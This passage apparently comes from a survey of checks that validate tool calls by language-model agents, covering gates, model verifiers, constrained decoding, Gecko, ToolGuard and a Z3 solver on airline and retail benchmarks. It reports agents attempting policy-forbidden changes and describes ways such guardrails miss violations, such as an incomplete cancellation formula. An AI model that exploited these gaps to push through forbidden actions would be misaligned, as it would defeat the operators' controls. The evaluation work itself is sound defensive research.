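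A simpler test uses only the tasks whose result changed. If Kang and colleagues' verifier had no effect, each of the 25 changes would be equally likely to be for better or worse, and they calculate that a split as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about three times in a thousand. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests because all three agents attempted the same 50 tasks, so the 25 changes aren't fully independent.

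### Adding and removing layers

When there are several layers, the credit each one gets depends on the design of the experiment. Suppose an eligibility gate alone fixes 15 failures, a verifier alone fixes 12, and the two together fix 20. Seven of those 20 are failures that either layer would have fixed alone.

| Design | Credit to the gate | Credit to the verifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each layer alone | 15 | 12 | 27 |
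| Add the gate, then the verifier | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Add the verifier, then the gate | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Remove one layer from the pair | 8 | 5 | 13 |

Adding layers in turn always gives shares that add up to the total, but the earlier layer gets credit for all seven shared fixes. Removing one layer at a time measures what an operator would lose by switching that layer off. This method credits neither layer with the seven shared fixes, and two layers that do exactly the same job would both appear useless. Averaging over the possible orders gives the gate 11.5 and the verifier 8.5, which add up to 20, but it requires testing every combination of layers. Five layers have 32 combinations, so 50 tasks with five trials each would require 8,000 runs.

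Reddy and colleagues removed five gates one at a time. Success fell by 2 points without the cancellation gate and rose by 3, 3, 4 and 6 points without the others. If these effects were additive, removing all five gates would raise success by 14 points, yet the suite they settled on, which contains four of the five, also raised success substantially. Chance probably explains part of this discrepancy. The gate that protects the number of passengers fired nine times and never blocked a correct call, so it's hard to see how removing it could gain 4 points. They report no intervals for these effects. Their conclusion that the cancellation gate provides almost all the benefit is better supported by its record of correct blocks than by a 2-point change.

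Removing a component can also break the components that remain. Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from a verifier that still had to apply a policy requiring the customer's explicit consent. The agent then failed all 104 runs on tasks that required a database change. This verifier depended on the dialogue, but the experiment doesn't show how well a verifier designed to work without it would perform.

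Even a clean comparison of one layer with none can combine the effect of blocking a call with the effect of the message explaining the block. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of their gain may come from the message. A third condition, in which the gate returned only the word "rejected", would separate the two effects. Kang and colleagues included a related control in which the agent rechecks each proposed change itself. This tests whether their verifier does more than give the agent another chance to think.

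### Injected faults

Researchers can also plant errors instead of waiting for an agent to make them. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) describes a testing framework with three layers that check recorded runs when developers build a new version of an agent. The policy layer checks which tools the agent called and with what arguments. The grounding layer checks whether identifiers, quotations and numbers in the agent's answer appear in the tools' results. The trajectory layer checks the order of the calls.

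Gupta wrote 55 synthetic records for the test. Thirty contain one fault each, ten for each of the three layers, and 25 contain none. Each layer alone correctly classified 35 records, the 25 good ones and its own ten faulty ones, and the three layers together correctly classified all 55. In one faulty record, a user asks for a product's details, and the workflow allows only a direct lookup by product number, but the agent searches the catalogue first. Both tools are permitted and the answer is correct, so only the trajectory layer rejects the run.

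The layers separate neatly because of how Gupta wrote the records. For example, a record with a policy fault may specify no expected order of calls, so the trajectory layer has nothing to reject. Gupta acknowledges that the records were constructed so that each layer would miss 20 faults. The test confirms that each layer's code detects the faults it was written for without rejecting the good records. It provides no evidence about how often real agents make each kind of error or how much the layers would overlap in practice. Because no live model took part, it also couldn't show whether an agent recovers after a rejection.

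A real error can break rules in several layers at once. Gupta's pipeline stops at the first layer that rejects a record, and Reddy and colleagues' suite stops at the first gate that rejects a call, so rejection counts are biased toward whichever check runs earlier. Running every check and recording all the verdicts would show the overlap, and would add almost no computing time when the checks are code. Gupta's three layers together took about three microseconds per record.

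### A baseline rebuilt from logs

Some researchers estimate how often a system would fail unchecked without running it unchecked. *Model-Driven Requirements Configuration with Three-Valued Uncertainty Scoring* (Ibrahim, 2026) does this for a system that chooses a software product's requirements from a fixed catalogue, based on a customer's description. The catalogue has rules. For example, a product must use exactly one of two databases. A language model proposes selections step by step. A validator written in code rejects any proposal that breaks a rule and returns a list of errors, and the model tries again.

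Ibrahim tested the system on 37 descriptions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The validator rejected 56 proposals in 19 of the 37 cases. In two cases the model never satisfied all the rules, and six errors remained. For the baseline, Ibrahim assumed that every case with at least one rejection would have ended in a violation. On that assumption, the validator reduced the share of cases with a violation from 51.4% (19 cases) to 5.4% (2 cases).

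The reconstruction assumes that every rejected proposal would have survived to the end. Without the validator, the model might have noticed a missing requirement a few steps later and added it. If anything, the reconstruction should therefore overstate the number of failing cases, because the validator never intervened in the other 18. Ibrahim also ran the plain model with no validator, and its output broke a rule in 64.9% of cases. That is more than the reconstruction allows, so the plain model probably differed from the full system in other ways. Still, the result suggests that the high baseline is not just a product of the assumption.

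This kind of reconstruction can't detect failures that the validator caused. The rules used to reject proposals also define what counts as a violation, so no rejection can count as wrong. It also misses problems that the rules don't cover. When Ibrahim replaced the small model with the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, no output broke a rule, but the share of selected requirements that were correct fell from 94% to 72%.

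The assumption is riskier for an agent that talks to customers. If a forbidden change goes through, the customer hears about it and may object or ask for something else, and the log of the checked run contains none of that conversation.

### Counting blocked calls

A blocked call counts as an error when measuring how often the agent tries to break the rules, but not when measuring the final state. Kang and colleagues therefore keep two counts. Their "verdict view" includes every attempted mutating call, and their "runtime view" includes only the calls that ran. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the verifier judged 247 attempts in 200 runs and blocked 109. Only 125 mutating calls ran, partly because the tools rejected some calls that the verifier had passed.

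Counting attempted changes from the transcripts would be misleading. Kang and colleagues' verifier deletes blocked calls from the transcript, while ToolGuard, Zwerdling and colleagues' system of code checks, leaves them in with an error message. The transcripts therefore show 234 attempted changes by GPT-5.4 under ToolGuard and only 136 under the verifier, but the verifier's log shows 247.

Blocked calls can also corrupt the score. To score a run, τ²-bench replays the agent's recorded calls in a fresh environment without gates. If the record still contains a cancellation that a gate blocked, the replay may carry it out, and the run then fails because of a cancellation that never happened in the original run. This would lower the score more when the gates worked better. Reddy and colleagues therefore remove rejected calls from the record before the replay.

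### Precision, recall and block rate

Researchers also measure a validator by its verdicts on individual calls. A true block, unlike a false block, stops a wrong call, and a miss is a wrong call that the validator lets through. The usual measures are

precision = true blocks / all blocks,

recall = true blocks / (true blocks + misses),

block rate = all blocks / all calls checked.

A validator that blocks everything has perfect recall and a block rate of 100%, so recall means little without one of the other two.

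Deciding which calls were wrong is the hard part. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the reference solution and counted the block as false if the reference makes the same call. Only 2 of their baggage gate's 42 blocks were true, a precision of 5%. For the gate that requires the agent to read a record before changing it, 70 of 90 blocks were true, or 78%. That figure may understate the gate's precision. The gate is meant to stop near-misses, but a blocked near-miss counts as a false block because the reference contains the same change.

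Kang and colleagues label calls by the task they occur in. On the 24 airline tasks where the agent should refuse, every block counts as true, and on the other 26 every block counts as false. With GPT-5.4, this gives 14 true blocks, 95 false ones and no misses, so recall is 100% and precision would be 13%. They don't report precision, and it can't be measured with these labels, because some blocks counted as false may be correct. For example, an agent working on a legitimate request may propose the change before the customer has agreed to it. The recall figures are based on few calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted only four changes on the tasks where it should refuse, and the verifier blocked three of them, so the 95% interval for the verifier's recall with that model runs from 30% to 95%.

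These measures can't replace counts of fixed and failed runs. An agent may fail a task after a true block or recover from a false one. An agent that submits the same forbidden call nine times also adds nine true blocks but at most one fixed run.

### Correcting for scorer errors

The accounting so far takes the scorer's verdicts as correct. Let p be the true failure rate and q the observed one. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of failed runs that the scorer marks as failed, and specificity, Sp, is the share of good runs that it marks as good. The observed failures are the real failures that the scorer catches plus the good runs that it wrongly fails:

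q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

In the invented case, the observed failure rate fell from 80/200 = 0.40 to 66/200 = 0.33. Suppose that Se is 0.95 and Sp is 0.90. The true rates are then

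- without checks, (0.40 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.353
- with checks, (0.33 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.271

so net removal is 23%, not 17.5%. The scorer wrongly fails 10% of good runs whether or not the checks are on, and no check can prevent those failures. They make up part of the baseline and so dilute the improvement. The sensitivity cancels out of this percentage, because missed failures shrink the baseline and the improvement in the same proportion. If false failures outnumber false passes, as they did in the validity audit of τ²-bench retail, uncorrected results will tend to understate what checks achieve.

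Se and Sp are also estimates, which come from comparing a person's verdicts on a sample of runs with the scorer's. If the specificity of 0.90 came from 100 good runs, its 95% interval would be about 0.84 to 0.96, and net removal could be from 19% to 29% even if the observed failure rates were exact. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, with a less accurate judge, an interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 human-checked answers, no matter how many answers the judge grades.

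The calculation also assumes that Se and Sp are the same with and without checks. If specificity fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when the checks were on, net removal in the invented case would be 31%, and if it rose to 0.93, net removal would be 16%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a shared correction increased the error. Two small models answered biology questions from a public benchmark, and the better one led by 4.8 percentage points. A model judge graded the worse model's answers more accurately, and its scores put the better model 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. A different method, which used separate human labels for each model, ranked the models correctly but overestimated the lead at about 15 points.

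The assumption is doubtful for semantic checks because they change which failures remain. A gate stops forbidden writes, which are easy to detect by comparing databases. In some of those runs the agent then gives up, and the comparison misses this failure if the reference state is also unchanged. This lowers sensitivity when the gate is on, so the gate appears to remove more failures than it does. If blocked calls stay in the record used for the replay, they add false failures only to the runs with checks, so the gate appears to remove fewer failures than it does.

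Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each system and reporting the difference. For a test of a validation layer, people would reread a sample of runs from both conditions. The runs whose result changed (30 pairs in the invented case) are a good place to start, because random scoring errors, like luck, inflate the counts of both fixed and caused failures. Rereading only those pairs would miss every task that the scorer got wrong in both conditions.

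## How much failure do checks on the form and content of arguments remove?

Checks on form remove many failures from small models that write broken calls, but few or none from models whose calls already parse. Checks on content can catch more. One content check detects about two-thirds of the wrong argument values in a benchmark of simple calls, but removing that check from a larger system lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. Most of that system's gain came from a model that judged whether the whole task was finished. In another test, three checks together fixed a fifth of a strong agent's failures. Bad arguments were probably too rare to explain more than about half of those fixes.

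### Forcing a call into the right form

A language model writes a call one token (a word or part of one) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero, so the model can only write calls of the declared form, and a later schema check has nothing to reject. In a field for the length of a meeting, for example, the constraint permits only digits but does not favor 30 over 180.

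In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured the effect of checking arguments on single-call BFCL tasks, using five runs of 40 tasks each.

| Model | Valid form, free | Valid form, constrained | Correct call, free | Correct call, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

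Llama and Mistral already wrote valid calls, and the constraint did not change their accuracy at all. For Qwen3-8B it raised validity by 15.5 points and accuracy by only 5.5. The two figures differ because a correct call needs valid form, the right function and the right values, and the constraint guarantees only the form. If it left the calls that already parsed unchanged, then

accuracy gain = share of calls repaired × share of those with the right content = 0.155 × 0.355 = 0.055.

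Repair made 31 of 200 calls readable, and 11 of those were correct. The other 20 were still wrong, so failures fell from 96 to 85, or by 11%.

The accuracy scores in this test are strangely low. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.5% for the related Qwen3-14B on BFCL's simple tasks, and that model's larger size is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Verma's prompts or scoring may have caused many calls that were right in substance to be counted as failures, so the true share of failures that the constraint can remove may differ from the share measured here.

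Smaller models can gain much more. *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports that constrained decoding raised Llama-3.2-3B's share of correct calls on an earlier version of BFCL from 33.1% to 77.8%, removing two-thirds of the failures. Without the constraint, only 40.7% of that model's output fitted the schema. The same paper reports that 67% of Llama-3.1-8B's output was valid, while Verma found 100%, so the amount of invalid output seems to depend on the prompt and the surrounding software as well as the model.

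The remaining failures are wrong choices, such as calling the wrong one of the available functions. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), the software allowed the model to name only available functions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters still picked the wrong function in 24.5% of cases, and one with 7 billion did so in 9.5%. When the model wrote 32 tokens of reasoning first, it always picked the right function, and every remaining failure was in the arguments.

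### Errors that the constraint adds

A constraint on form can also make the content worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough for local devices, turn 200 meeting requests into calendar calls. Every call was valid whether the prompt asked for the right format or the decoder enforced it, but 183 were correct with the prompt alone and only 96 with enforcement. In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, the duration was the only wrong field. For example, one user asked for 30 minutes with Leo, and the model wrote a call for 180 minutes. Ray attributes such losses to small models having too little capacity to solve a problem and format the answer at the same time. But a general shortage of capacity should have caused errors in other fields too, so the cause may be specific to how this model fills in the duration.

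Other measurements differ on how much enforcing a format lowers performance, and on whether it does at all. On mathematical word problems, Verma compared asking for a format with enforcing it, and enforcement lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25.3 points but Qwen3-8B's by only 1.2. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that constrained output matches or beats free output when the prompt and the expected format stay the same, with gains of up to 17.4%. Ray also found that a small model, SmolLM2, did better with the constraint because its free output was so often broken. The safest conclusion is that the effect varies by model and setup and can't be inferred from a validity rate of 100%.

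A constraint may also make a model less likely to decline. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave three small Qwen3 models 200 requests that one of ten listed tools could serve and 200 that no listed tool could, in English and Korean. The constraint forced the models to answer with a tool's name or "None". Compared with free generation, it raised accuracy on the requests that needed a tool in all six combinations of model and language. On the requests that no tool could serve, it lowered accuracy in four of the six combinations, by up to 29.5 points, and did not clearly raise it in any. Such a drop matters for an agent that must often refuse, as in τ²-bench's airline tasks. The largest model Lee tested had 4 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

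Repairing a rejected call carries a similar risk. In *ContractRL*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) damaged valid calls, then gave models the error and its location and had them repair the calls. When the model rewrote the whole call freely, 91.5% of the repaired calls did the right thing, compared with 88.8% when a schema constrained the rewrite. Their method, which lets the model edit only a few fields or give up, reached 93.6% with about a tenth as many unrelated changes. Part of that advantage comes from extra training, because a simpler model that also edited single fields reached 90.8%.

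### Gecko's checks on meaning

Gecko, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, lets an agent try out its plan in a simulation before it uses the real tools. The simulation works as follows:

1. Rules in code check that the function exists, that all required arguments are present, that there are no undeclared ones, and that each value fits the declared type, range, format and list of options.
2. A helper model checks the values against the written description of each parameter. A stock-price function may accept any string but need a ticker symbol, so "Apple Inc." passes the rules and fails here. The helper also looks for wrong date formats and implausible numbers, such as an interest rate above 1.
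3. If the call passes, a model invents a response that fits the schema and agrees with earlier responses.
4. A model updates a written summary of the situation. If the cart held three apples and the call removed one, the summary now lists two.
5. When the agent has finished its plan, a judge model compares the calls and the summary with a checklist drawn from the user's request. If something is missing, it lists what remains, and the agent starts again from the original state.

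The agent gets up to three retries. Once the judge accepts a plan, the software adds it to the user's message as guidance, and the agent carries out the task with the real tools. If the judge accepts no plan, the agent works without guidance. Gecko does not block calls, so the agent can still make a bad call that was not in the plan.

To test the first two steps, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write calls for simple BFCL tasks drawn from real use. People sorted the wrong calls into errors of form and errors of meaning. The rules caught every error of form. The helper caught 63% to 71% of the errors of meaning, depending on the model behind it, and neither check rejected a correct call. The helper is instructed to accept a value whenever it is uncertain, which partly explains both the errors it missed and the lack of false rejections. Its instructions also give 0 to 12 as an example of a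 reasonable range for a clock hour, which could lead it to reject 15:00, so it may reject correct calls to other tools.

In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), a model reviewed BFCL calls before they ran, but accuracy on simple calls rose only from 92.4% to 92.8%. The reviewer marked valid calls as incomplete because they had no results, though the calls had not run yet. This caused needless extra rounds in 23% of cases.

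### The source of Gecko's gain

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of Gecko one at a time, with GPT-4o on BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without Gecko | 61.0% |
| Full Gecko | 72.0% |
| Without argument validation (rules and helper) | 70.5% |
| Without the summary of the situation | 68.0% |
| Without the judge's feedback | 61.5% |

The judge accounts for nearly all of the gain. Without it, the software accepted any attempt that contained a call, so the agent almost never retried. Simply trying again also helps somewhat. When GPT-4o answered five times and the software took the majority answer, accuracy was 66.0%. The judge's comments on what was missing probably explain much of the remaining difference.

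The small measured effect of argument validation excludes errors that the judge would also have caught, because the test removed only one part at a time. Zhang and colleagues did not test the validator on its own. The 1.5-point difference is also close to the noise. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 tasks, so the difference would be three tasks. Replacing the validator's small helper model with the stronger GPT-4o lowered accuracy by half a point, although GPT-4o had detected slightly more errors in the separate test.

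Arguments may matter more in tasks that need a single call. On the simplest of those, Gecko cut GPT-4o's failures from 7.25% to 3.5%, but there is no ablation for these tasks. Zhang and colleagues classified 19 single-turn tasks that Gecko fixed, some of which may have needed several calls. Nine involved wrong or missing arguments, and ten involved missing or extra calls. Of the 28 multi-turn tasks they classified, 16 involved incomplete plans and 12 involved wrong arguments, with some tasks counted under both. They classified only tasks that Gecko fixed, not any that it broke.

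The whole system also helps newer models, though by fewer points in customer service, where they fail less often.

| Tasks | Model | Success without Gecko | Success with Gecko | Net removal of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL multi-turn | GPT-4o | 61.0% | 72.0% | 28% |
| BFCL multi-turn | GPT-5.5 | 60.0% | 65.5% | 14% |
| τ²-bench retail | GPT-4o | 62.9% | 69.3% | 17% |
| τ²-bench retail | GPT-5.5 | 85.1% | 87.7% | 17% |
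| τ²-bench airline | GPT-4o | 45.5% | 52.0% | 12% |
| τ²-bench airline | GPT-5.5 | 86.0% | 88.0% | 14% |

The last row amounts to four runs out of 200, which could easily be chance. Gecko also increased GPT-4o's token use on the multi-turn tasks from 30,000 to 109,000 per task.

### The guardrails of GuardianAgentBench

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardianAgentBench*, tested three checks that run before each tool call. Most of the team works at Vectara, a company with its own agent platform. The benchmark has 580 scenarios with simulated tools, in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. The checks are:

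- Argument validation, which tests whether the arguments fit the schema and make sense in context.
- A tool coverage check, which looks for a required call that the agent skipped, such as checking for conflicts before creating an event.
- A relevance and cost check, which looks for redundant or irrelevant calls.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes the decisions in all three guardrails, so they are verifiers in the sense used here, although Naik and colleagues call them rule-based. Each one receives the conversation, the list of tools and the proposed call. If any guardrail flags a problem, the agent receives the combined criticism and may revise its plan twice. After that, the software blocks the call and alerts a person.

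With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, on a framework called LlamaIndex, the guardrails had the following effect.

| | Passes with guardrails | Fails with guardrails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes without guardrails | 427 | 2 | 429 |
| Fails without guardrails | 30 | 121 | 151 |
| Total | 457 | 123 | 580 |

Gross removal was 19.9%, and net removal, which subtracts new failures, was 18.5%. Of the 429 scenarios that had passed without the guardrails, two (0.5%) failed with them. Naik and colleagues call this the false positive rate, but it is a share of scenarios, not of correct calls that the guardrails blocked. It is also surprisingly low, since rerunning an unchanged agent would usually turn more than two passes into failures. Naik and colleagues may have counted only the failures that a block caused.

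Across six models, the guardrails raised the average score by 2.8 points (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 7.7 points (DeepSeek-V3.2). Adding safety instructions to the prompt produced 5.5 points of DeepSeek's 7.7-point gain but barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's score.

Naik and colleagues tested the three guardrails only together, so they did not directly measure what argument validation contributed, but the types of failure put a rough limit on it. Invalid or missing arguments made up 15.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's tool-use failures, while missing calls made up 45.8%. About 18% of scenarios had a tool-use failure, so about 16 of the 580 scenarios failed mainly because of arguments. A perfect argument check could therefore explain at most about half of the 30 recoveries. For the other five models on LlamaIndex, arguments made up between 4.8% and 12.7% of tool-use failures.

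The benchmark's design may overstate how much the guardrails help. It compares an agent's calls with a reference sequence and usually counts unnecessary calls as failures, so a check that removes a harmless extra lookup can turn a failure into a pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the scenarios and reference answers and judged the runs, so the calls the guardrails treat as required may match the reference answers better than they match a user's needs. However, the model's judgments matched people's in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

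### Plausible values and forbidden calls

The 180-minute meeting has a valid number and a plausible length, so a check would have to compare it with the user's request, not just the schema and the parameter's description, to find the error. Zhang and colleagues write that Gecko's helper sees the user's task, but the instructions they publish cover only comparing the arguments with the schema and its descriptions. A helper that followed those instructions would accept 180 minutes. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), the failures that remain under constrained decoding also have a valid function and valid types but a wrong value, for example in the location field of a weather call.

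A wrong reservation code is harder to detect. Every code in an airline's database has the same form, and no description of the field can show which booking the customer means. Gecko's results on τ²-bench illustrate the value of real records. GPT-5-mini's success rate on airline tasks rose from 57.0% to 59.5% with every tool simulated, and to 65.0% when lookups went to the real database and only calls that change data were simulated.

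The airline's ban on refunding an uninsured ticket booked 13 days ago does not appear in the cancellation function's schema either. Gecko's simulated tools could make such a cancellation look acceptable, because they are instructed to report success for changes and not to invent restrictions beyond the tool's definition. Gecko applies the written policy only through the judge's checklist. When Zhang and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy on BFCL, it accepted one in eight failed attempts.

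## How much failure do checks against stored data and policy rules remove?

In three studies, checks that compare a proposed change with the database and the written policy removed between 18% and 27% of failed runs on τ²-bench's airline tasks. They removed far fewer in retail, where the tools already enforce many of the rules. In a study of small models across three domains, slightly more runs failed with the checks than without them. The checks stop nearly all violations of the rules they encode, but many runs fail for reasons that no rule covers, and agents often fail to find an acceptable plan after a check blocks a change.

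### Four gates for an airline

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates by hand from the airline policy.

| Gate | Calls it checks | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | cancel_reservation | Cancellations that the fare, booking time, insurance or flown segments rule out |
| Baggage | update_reservation_baggages | Wrong charges for free bags, and removal of bags against the policy |
| Passenger count | update_reservation_passengers | Any change in the number of passengers |
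| Read before write | Any write to a record | Writes to a record that the agent has not read in this session |

The last gate also needs a log of what the agent has read, since the database doesn't record lookups.

The agent was gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and gpt-4.1 played the customer. Over five runs of each of the 50 tasks, the agent succeeded in 74 of 250 runs without the gates and 105 of 250 with them. The gain is 12.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.0 to 21.2. Failures fell from 176 to 145, so

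net removal = 31/176 = 18%.

In the larger repeat, with 15 runs per task, the agent succeeded in 231 of 750 runs without the gates and 323 with them, so the gates again removed a net 18% of failures. The agent was also more consistent with the gates. In the first experiment, it succeeded in all five runs on 4 of the 50 tasks without them and on 13 with them.

With gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, successes rose from 153 to 179 of 250 runs, which removes 26 of 97 failures, or 27%. Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive because they did not repeat it and the interval for the gain, 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, almost reaches zero. This stronger model still attempted calls that broke the rules, and the gates rejected calls in 43 of the 250 runs. Newer models may attempt such calls less often.

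### Gains on the tasks where a gate fired

If the gates caused the improvement, it should occur mainly on tasks where they rejected something. Reddy and colleagues therefore split the 50 tasks by whether any gate fired in the gated runs.

| Tasks for gpt-4o-mini | Runs | Failures without gates | Failures with gates | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gate fired (26 tasks) | 130 | 112 | 87 | +19.2 points |
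| No gate fired (24 tasks) | 120 | 64 | 58 | +5.0 points |

The tasks where a gate fired provide 25 of the 31 extra successes, and the interval for their gain runs from 6.9 to 33.1 points. For the other tasks it runs from −5.0 to 14.2, so their gain could easily be chance. Weighting each change by its share of the tasks gives the overall figure:

(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4 points.

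A cautious reader could credit the gates with only the 25 successes, which would lower net removal from 18% to 14%.

The split probably contributes to the 5-point gain. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden cancellation in one run out of five on some task. If it happens to make no such attempt in the five gated runs, the task goes into the group where no gate fired. The ungated runs were not selected this way, so the comparison favours the gated runs even though the gates did nothing. The same selection makes the gates look less effective on the other tasks, so 19.2 points may be slightly too low.

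The contrast is sharper with gpt-5.2, whose successes doubled from 30 to 60 of 90 runs on the 18 tasks where a gate fired, but fell from 123 to 119 of 160 on the rest. Even among those 18 tasks, the agent did worse with the gates on three. Reddy and colleagues had chosen the four gates using gpt-4o-mini, and they conclude that a suite tuned on one model may block too much with another.

### Why most silent failures survived

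Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures were silent, meaning that no tool returned an error. If that share holds for the 176 failed runs, about 137 of them were silent. The gates reduced failures by only 31.

Gates miss some failures partly because an agent can fail silently without breaking any rule they encode, as when it completes only the first half of a request. Gates rejected at least one call in only 83 of the 250 gated runs. On the 24 tasks where no gate rejected a call, 58 of 120 runs failed.

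The other reason is that blocking a bad call doesn't complete the task. The agent failed 87 of the 130 runs in which a gate fired. In task 39, the clearest case, the agent kept running into the rejection instead of looking for a plan that the policy allowed, and it failed all five runs. The gate may have prevented a wrongful change each time, which would matter to a real airline, but the benchmark gives no credit for that.

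A block is most valuable when the task requires only a refusal. In task 48, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates succeeded in 16 of 16 runs across several models and settings, while agents without them succeeded in at most 1 of 16 in any condition.

### An audit of the gates

The full audit of blocked calls pools several sets of runs and includes a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, which Reddy and colleagues tested but left out of the main suite. The last column shows how success changed when they removed each gate from the set of five.

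| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | False blocks | Precision | Change after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 points |

The block counts are more informative than the removal effects, which are noisy. The cancellation gate made 161 of the 257 correct blocks and no false ones, while the baggage gate made 40 of the 63 false blocks. Reddy and colleagues kept the baggage gate in the main suite to avoid picking the best combination after seeing the results. Correcting that gate might therefore raise net removal above 18%. A larger suite of six gates, which they treat as an upper bound, reached 115 successes in 250 runs, a net removal of 23%.

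The paper offers the cancellation gate's perfect record as partial evidence that the gate was not fitted to the 50 test tasks. This is weak evidence, because a gate fitted to those tasks would also have a perfect record on them. The better evidence is that the cancellation rules come from the written policy, which applies to any booking.

### Tools that already enforce the rules

The retail tools in τ²-bench largely enforce their own rules, and adding a set of retail gates did not help. Across eight tasks, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, and the interval for the change includes zero. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a coding mistake that made a gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

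They also tried a gate on 200 multi-turn BFCL tasks. It never fired, and accuracy went from 52.5% to 51.0%, within the variation between runs. The gate checked calls only against the schema, so the result is weak evidence about gates that read stored data. BFCL's tools usually return an error for a bad call, and most of the failures came from wrong sequences of calls or mismatched states.

A search found no other benchmark that combines permissive tools, rules that a program can check against the data, and customers who tempt the agent to break those rules. The closest was WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks. Its requests don't tempt the agent to break rules, so only one of five rules ever fired.

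Results also depend heavily on which tasks researchers count. In the same runs that gave the 12.4-point gain, success rose by 30.0 points on eight airline tasks with many forbidden writes, which provided 12 of the 31 extra successes. The difference is larger for FORGE, a system described below. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) cites a FORGE result on six selected airline and retail tasks, where success rose from 58% to 98%. When FORGE's developers ran every airline task, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%.

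### ToolGuard's generated code

Writing gates by hand takes time, so Zwerdling and colleagues had language models write them. Their system, ToolGuard, builds its gates before the agent goes into service:

1. A model reads the policy and lists the rules for each tool, along with the sentences that support each rule.
2. For each rule, it writes examples of requests that comply and requests that don't.
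3. A model turns the examples into software tests and writes a Python function that checks the rule.
4. The software runs the tests and sends any failures back to the model, which repairs the function. This repeats until every test passes or the attempts run out.

When the agent later calls a tool, the Python functions for that tool run first. They can read the arguments and the conversation and look up records. If a rule fails, the agent gets an explanation and has to revise its plan.

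The translation from policy to code was imperfect. GPT-4o, the best model at listing rules, found 77% of the policy passages that people had marked as relevant. GPT-4.1 then wrote code from that list, and the code passed 75% of 61 hand-written tests. When GPT-4.1 worked from a list prepared by people instead, its code passed 82%.

Zwerdling and colleagues tested generated code that blocks tool calls forbidden by policy. On 22 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, success rose from 45.0% to 68.5% with this code, a net reduction in failures of 43%. The estimated chance of succeeding in all ten runs of a task rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. In these 22 tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the test favours any system that blocks calls. The code failed more often on examples it should have allowed than on those it should have blocked. This could have caused false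 blocks on the other 28 tasks, but Zwerdling and colleagues did not report results for them.

An evaluation of ToolGuard also tested reminders, which Reddy and colleagues had not. Repeating the policy before each action, or only the list of rules for the tool, raised the ten-run figure to 27.3% at most. Repeating the full policy produced warnings in 141 of 220 runs, compared with 100 for ToolGuard's code, but helped much less. The agent could ignore a reminder, whereas ToolGuard stopped the call.

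### A logic solver and its missing facts

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) turns the airline policy into logical formulas. For each proposed call, GPT-4o extracts the relevant facts from the conversation and the arguments. The Z3 solver then tests whether those facts, the policy and the permission to make the call can all be true together. If they can't, the software blocks the call and sends the agent the conflicting statements. The agent gets up to three attempts at a new plan.

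This test is only as strict as the formulas. One automatically generated version of the cancellation rule said, in effect,

booked within 24 hours → cancellation allowed.

For a booking made 13 days ago, the left side of the formula is false, so the formula does not determine whether the airline allows the cancellation. The solver can set "allowed" to true without a contradiction, and the forbidden call passes. A correct rule has to list all the grounds for cancelling and exclude any others. People writing ordinary policies leave that exclusion unstated, and Winston and colleagues had to repair such rules by hand.

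A missing fact can also let a bad call pass, because the solver may choose any value for it that makes the call acceptable. If GPT-4o extracts a wrong booking date from what the customer said instead of using the reservation record, the solver will apply the rules correctly to the wrong date.

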